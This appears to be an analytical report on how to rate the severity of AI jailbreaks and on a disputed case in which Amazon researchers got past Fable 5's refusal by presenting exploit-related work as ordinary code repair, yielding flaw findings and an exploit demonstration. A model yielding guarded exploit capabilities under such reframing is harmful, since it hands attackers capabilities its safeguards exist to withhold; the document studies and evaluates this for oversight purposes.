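The forum's top rating for capability gain applies when a jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. Evaluators could test this directly for exploit writing by giving the jailbroken model and the unguarded version the same flaws and comparing the number of working exploits. The forum also treats capability gain as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Under Anthropic's addition, by contrast, a jailbreak with a very small gain can get a higher rating because it is broad, easy and public. The forum's arrangement seems better suited to this problem, since ease of use doesn't make a jailbreak valuable if it adds little capability.

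Ratings on the forum's scale, like those on Anthropic's, depend on what tools are already available. A jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic gives an attacker little, because criminals can already buy that service. The rating rises if the model makes the attack better than anything for sale. A company should still handle a finding rated zero through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

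CNAS's depth axis adds a missing distinction between techniques that get one forbidden answer from a model, those that keep working through a longer conversation, and those that last through a long task with tools. Writing a browser exploit usually takes many steps, so a technique that fails after the first answer is a much smaller threat. In its work on Fable 5, the British institute succeeded quickly on single questions but got unreliable results on longer tasks.

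The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects to companies owning the scale used to judge their models and would prefer that an independent standards body own it. It draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine matters, and the US government has stopped using them as the main basis for its repair deadlines. The newsletter says Anthropic's draft has the same omission because it treats a jailbroken customer-service chatbot like a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers.

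The objection about ownership also applies to the forum's framework. The objection about context is weaker for exploit generation, because an attacker can use a working exploit anywhere and it matters little which product generated it.

### The Amazon report

The best-known case these questions apply to is Amazon's research on Fable 5, which led to the June export order. The researchers got past a refusal by presenting the work as ordinary code repair. Public accounts differ on what the model then produced.

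| Account | What it says about the output |
|---|---|
| Sources familiar with the matter, speaking to Axios | Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security |
| Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, speaking to Axios | Fable could write "proofs of concept" |
| Moussouris, who read the research | Scripts for testing patches, made through a manual process of several steps |
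| Anthropic in mid-June, according to Windows Report | Relatively basic flaws, and no working exploit code |
| Anthropic on 30 June | A number of flaws, and in one case code demonstrating how to exploit one |

The first account comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and the second from Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so every answer from Fable 5 is in a sense an answer from Mythos. Reaching "parts of Mythos" therefore matters only if the answer needed the abilities that the classifiers guard.

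The middle three accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes Moussouris as saying that the prompts produced test scripts "that could be turned into proof of concept code" in several stages. That would explain why she describes patch tests while others describe proofs of concept. It would also fit Anthropic's claim, reported in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, that the safeguards had stopped the researchers from generating working exploits.

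Anthropic's later statement describes code "demonstrating how the relevant vulnerability could be exploited", which could mean a proof of concept or a simple exploit. A proof of concept would be consistent with the company's earlier statement, but a simple exploit would mean the safeguards had let through what Anthropic earlier said they stopped. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon between the two statements, so it may have learned something new. None of the accounts mentions the code running commands or reading protected data, so "proof of concept" is the safest description on the public evidence.

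It also matters which model produced the output. In Luta Security's account, the researchers put their requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, and output from Mythos would not be evidence about Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic attributes the flaws and the demonstration to Fable 5, and it is probably right, since it has the most to lose from that attribution. Fable 5's initial refusal to review the code also suggests that its safeguards were on.

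How much people contributed to the demonstration is in dispute. Anthropic writes that the model "produced" it, while Moussouris stresses the manual steps. Nobody has published those steps, so it is unclear whether people did something trivial, such as copying a script into a file, or worked out how to make a flaw do something useful, which is the skill that the classifiers are supposed to keep from attackers.

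Anthropic's most specific evidence is that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. The most important of these is the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Techzine calls open-source. If attackers can run it themselves, it doesn't matter whether the other seven would have refused. Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

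An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That argument concerns everything the model can do, while Anthropic's concerns one piece of code. Both can be true, because Amazon's researchers may have obtained something trivial through a gap that would also have let through something serious.

Someone could test this by applying the technique to a flaw that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 then wrote a working exploit, the government's alarm would look much more reasonable. If the classifiers blocked the attempt, or the model produced only another patch test, Anthropic's description of a "borderline case" would look accurate. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it has not published such a test.

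It is also unclear how often the technique worked. It yielded several flaws but only one exploit demonstration, which would score zero for breadth of exploit writing on the draft scale. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, while Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials. The calls don't establish that those companies ran their own tests, since they may have been passing on Amazon's findings or their own worries about them.

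### Two tests, two answers

Whether Amazon's researchers reached the guarded capability depends on whether they demonstrated an exploit or only a proof of concept. Anthropic's list of categories includes exploit development among the work to block, whether or not other models can do it, so an exploit would mean the safeguard failed. The list in force at the time was unclear on whether a proof of concept should be blocked.

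The severity scale would rate the same event only CJS-0. On Anthropic's account, eight other models could do the same, so the capability gain was zero and scoring ends there. The rating would not change even though newspapers soon described the technique, which would otherwise have earned it full marks for discoverability.

These answers are compatible because a safeguard can fail without exposing the capability it guards, just as a bank's alarm can fail when someone opens an empty drawer. Anthropic treated the jailbreak much this way, calling it minor but still training a classifier to stop it. Officials seem to have cared more about the safeguard's failure than about what it exposed. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

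Anthropic is a party to this dispute. It wrote the categories, drafted the scale, ran the comparison and wanted its product back on sale. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and declined to give details of its talks with officials. Moussouris is the closest to an outside witness. Willison (2026) reports her saying that Anthropic isn't paying her, but Anthropic chose her and she campaigned against the order. Axios reported that the administration responded by casting her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she described the scripts correctly.

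The sources may not all be describing the same document. The account on Willison's site calls it the White House's report, Axios calls it Amazon's, and Moussouris calls it a third-party research paper. Anthropic complained in June that it had seen only "verbal evidence", yet it had a paper to show her. The paper may have arrived after the complaint, or officials may have relied on evidence beyond the paper. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report or an analysis of it.

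### The claim about classified systems

Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into" classified systems. The Associated Press's more modest account describes weaknesses that the model identified in a test. Techzine repeats the stronger claim as something "we also know", writing that the National Security Agency had Mythos break into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours".

The claim concerns Mythos, so under either account it is not evidence that anyone got past Fable 5's safeguards. It might be evidence of what the underlying model can do. One account describes vulnerability information, and the other describes an intrusion. Finding vulnerabilities in a system is not the same as breaking into it, although a senator might reasonably be alarmed by either report.

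Neither a real break-in nor a success on a simulated network would show that the model had written a new exploit. The figure of "hours" is also hard to interpret without knowing what access the model started with, because an agent that begins with an employee's account has a much easier task than one that begins outside the network. The classified setting makes all of this difficult to check but does not strengthen the claim.

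### Records that would settle the two cases

| Question | Amazon report | Classified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | A log that names the model behind each answer | The version of Mythos and the date |
| Were the safeguards on? | All refusals, blocks and fallback notices | The safeguard settings during the test |
| What was the output? | The exploit demonstration, with results on flawed and repaired code | A list of weaknesses found, and proof of any access gained |
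| What did people add? | The full prompts and each manual step | The testers' instructions and the access the model started with |
| Can weaker models do it? | Anthropic's records for the eight models, with attempts, times and costs | The same test with an older model |
| Does it repeat? | The number of attempts, and a trial on a flaw that only the strongest models can exploit | The number of systems and attempts |
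| Who has checked it? | A signed account from CAISI or another body that repeated the work | A declassified summary from the agency that ran the test |

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for such cases. They would reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, try it on other companies' models, assess the risk and decide what to publish. This would have answered the most important questions about Amazon's report before or soon after the order. It would also mean that someone other than the developer made the comparison with weaker models.

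The agency has obvious reasons to keep the details of a test on classified systems secret. The case for keeping Amazon's report secret is weaker. Moussouris says the code contained either publicly known flaws or flaws the researchers had planted, and Anthropic says older models can reproduce the results. If both are right, publishing an edited version of the report would barely help attackers. If officials still think it would help attackers significantly, their reasons would be useful evidence that Anthropic's account is incomplete.
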